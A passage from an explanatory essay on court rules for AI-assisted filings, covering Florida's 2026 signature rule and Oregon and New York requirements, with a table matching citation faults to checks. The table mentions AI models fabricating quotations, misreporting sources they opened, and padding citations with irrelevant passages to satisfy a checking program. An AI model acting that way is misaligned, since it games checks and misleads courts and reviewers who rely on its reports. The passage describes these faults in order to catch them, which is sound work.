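Several Florida courts had ordered filers to disclose their use of AI and certify that their documents were accurate. In May 2026, the Supreme Court of Florida called these orders reasonable but said they had created a patchwork of different duties (*In re*, 2026). It barred courts from imposing them and amended the state's general rule on signatures. Since June 15, signing a filing has meant representing that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited", whether or not the signer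 has a lawyer. Penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

The new wording applies whether the error came from a chatbot, a colleague or a search engine, so Ghiorso's explanation would not help him in Florida. It may also be stricter than Rule 11. The older part of the Florida rule, on whether a filing has good grounds, covers only what the signer knows and believes, but the new part has no such limit. Under a literal reading, a signer who cites a fake case breaks the new part even after a careful search, though a judge could consider the search when choosing a penalty.

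But "accurately cited" is vague. It clearly covers a wrong volume number, probably a false quotation, and less certainly a real case described wrongly. The Oregon notice is clearer because it lists existence, quotations and paraphrases separately. New York's Part 161 is broader. According to the NY Daily Record (2026), people who plan to use AI in a filing must understand what it can and can't do and make sure that everything they submit is accurate.

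None of these rules lets a court see whether the checking was done. Courts could borrow from debate and require lawyers to attach the page each quotation comes from, with the quoted words highlighted. A lawyer can sign a certificate without opening a single case, but she would have to find the quoted words on the page to highlight them. The judge would also see the sentences before and after the quotation.

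### Which check catches which fault

| Fault | Most useful check | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated source | Search several databases, then have a person look for anything missing | Real works that no database holds, and fakes that a real document repeats |
| Altered or invented words | Copy quotations by position, and run a verbatim check on anything the model types | Errors in text extracted from PDFs, and exact words credited to the wrong speaker |
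| Misleading excerpt | Show the whole paragraph, and let an opponent with the source reply | Corrections several pages away, and readers who have no opponent |
| Straw argument | Have a person read far enough to learn the author's own view | Cases nobody questions, since no reliable automatic check exists |
| Claim that goes further than the source | Give a judge model the claim and the passage, then have a person read the doubtful cases | Subtle errors, and partial support that judges rate differently |
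| Claim with no citation | Have a program reject any claim that lacks a passage | Irrelevant passages that the model adds to satisfy the program |
| Source cited but not read | Compare the citations with a log of what the model opened | Pages that the model opened and then misreported |
| Source cited but not used | Run the removal test, or change a fact in the source | Duplicate sources and facts the model already knew |
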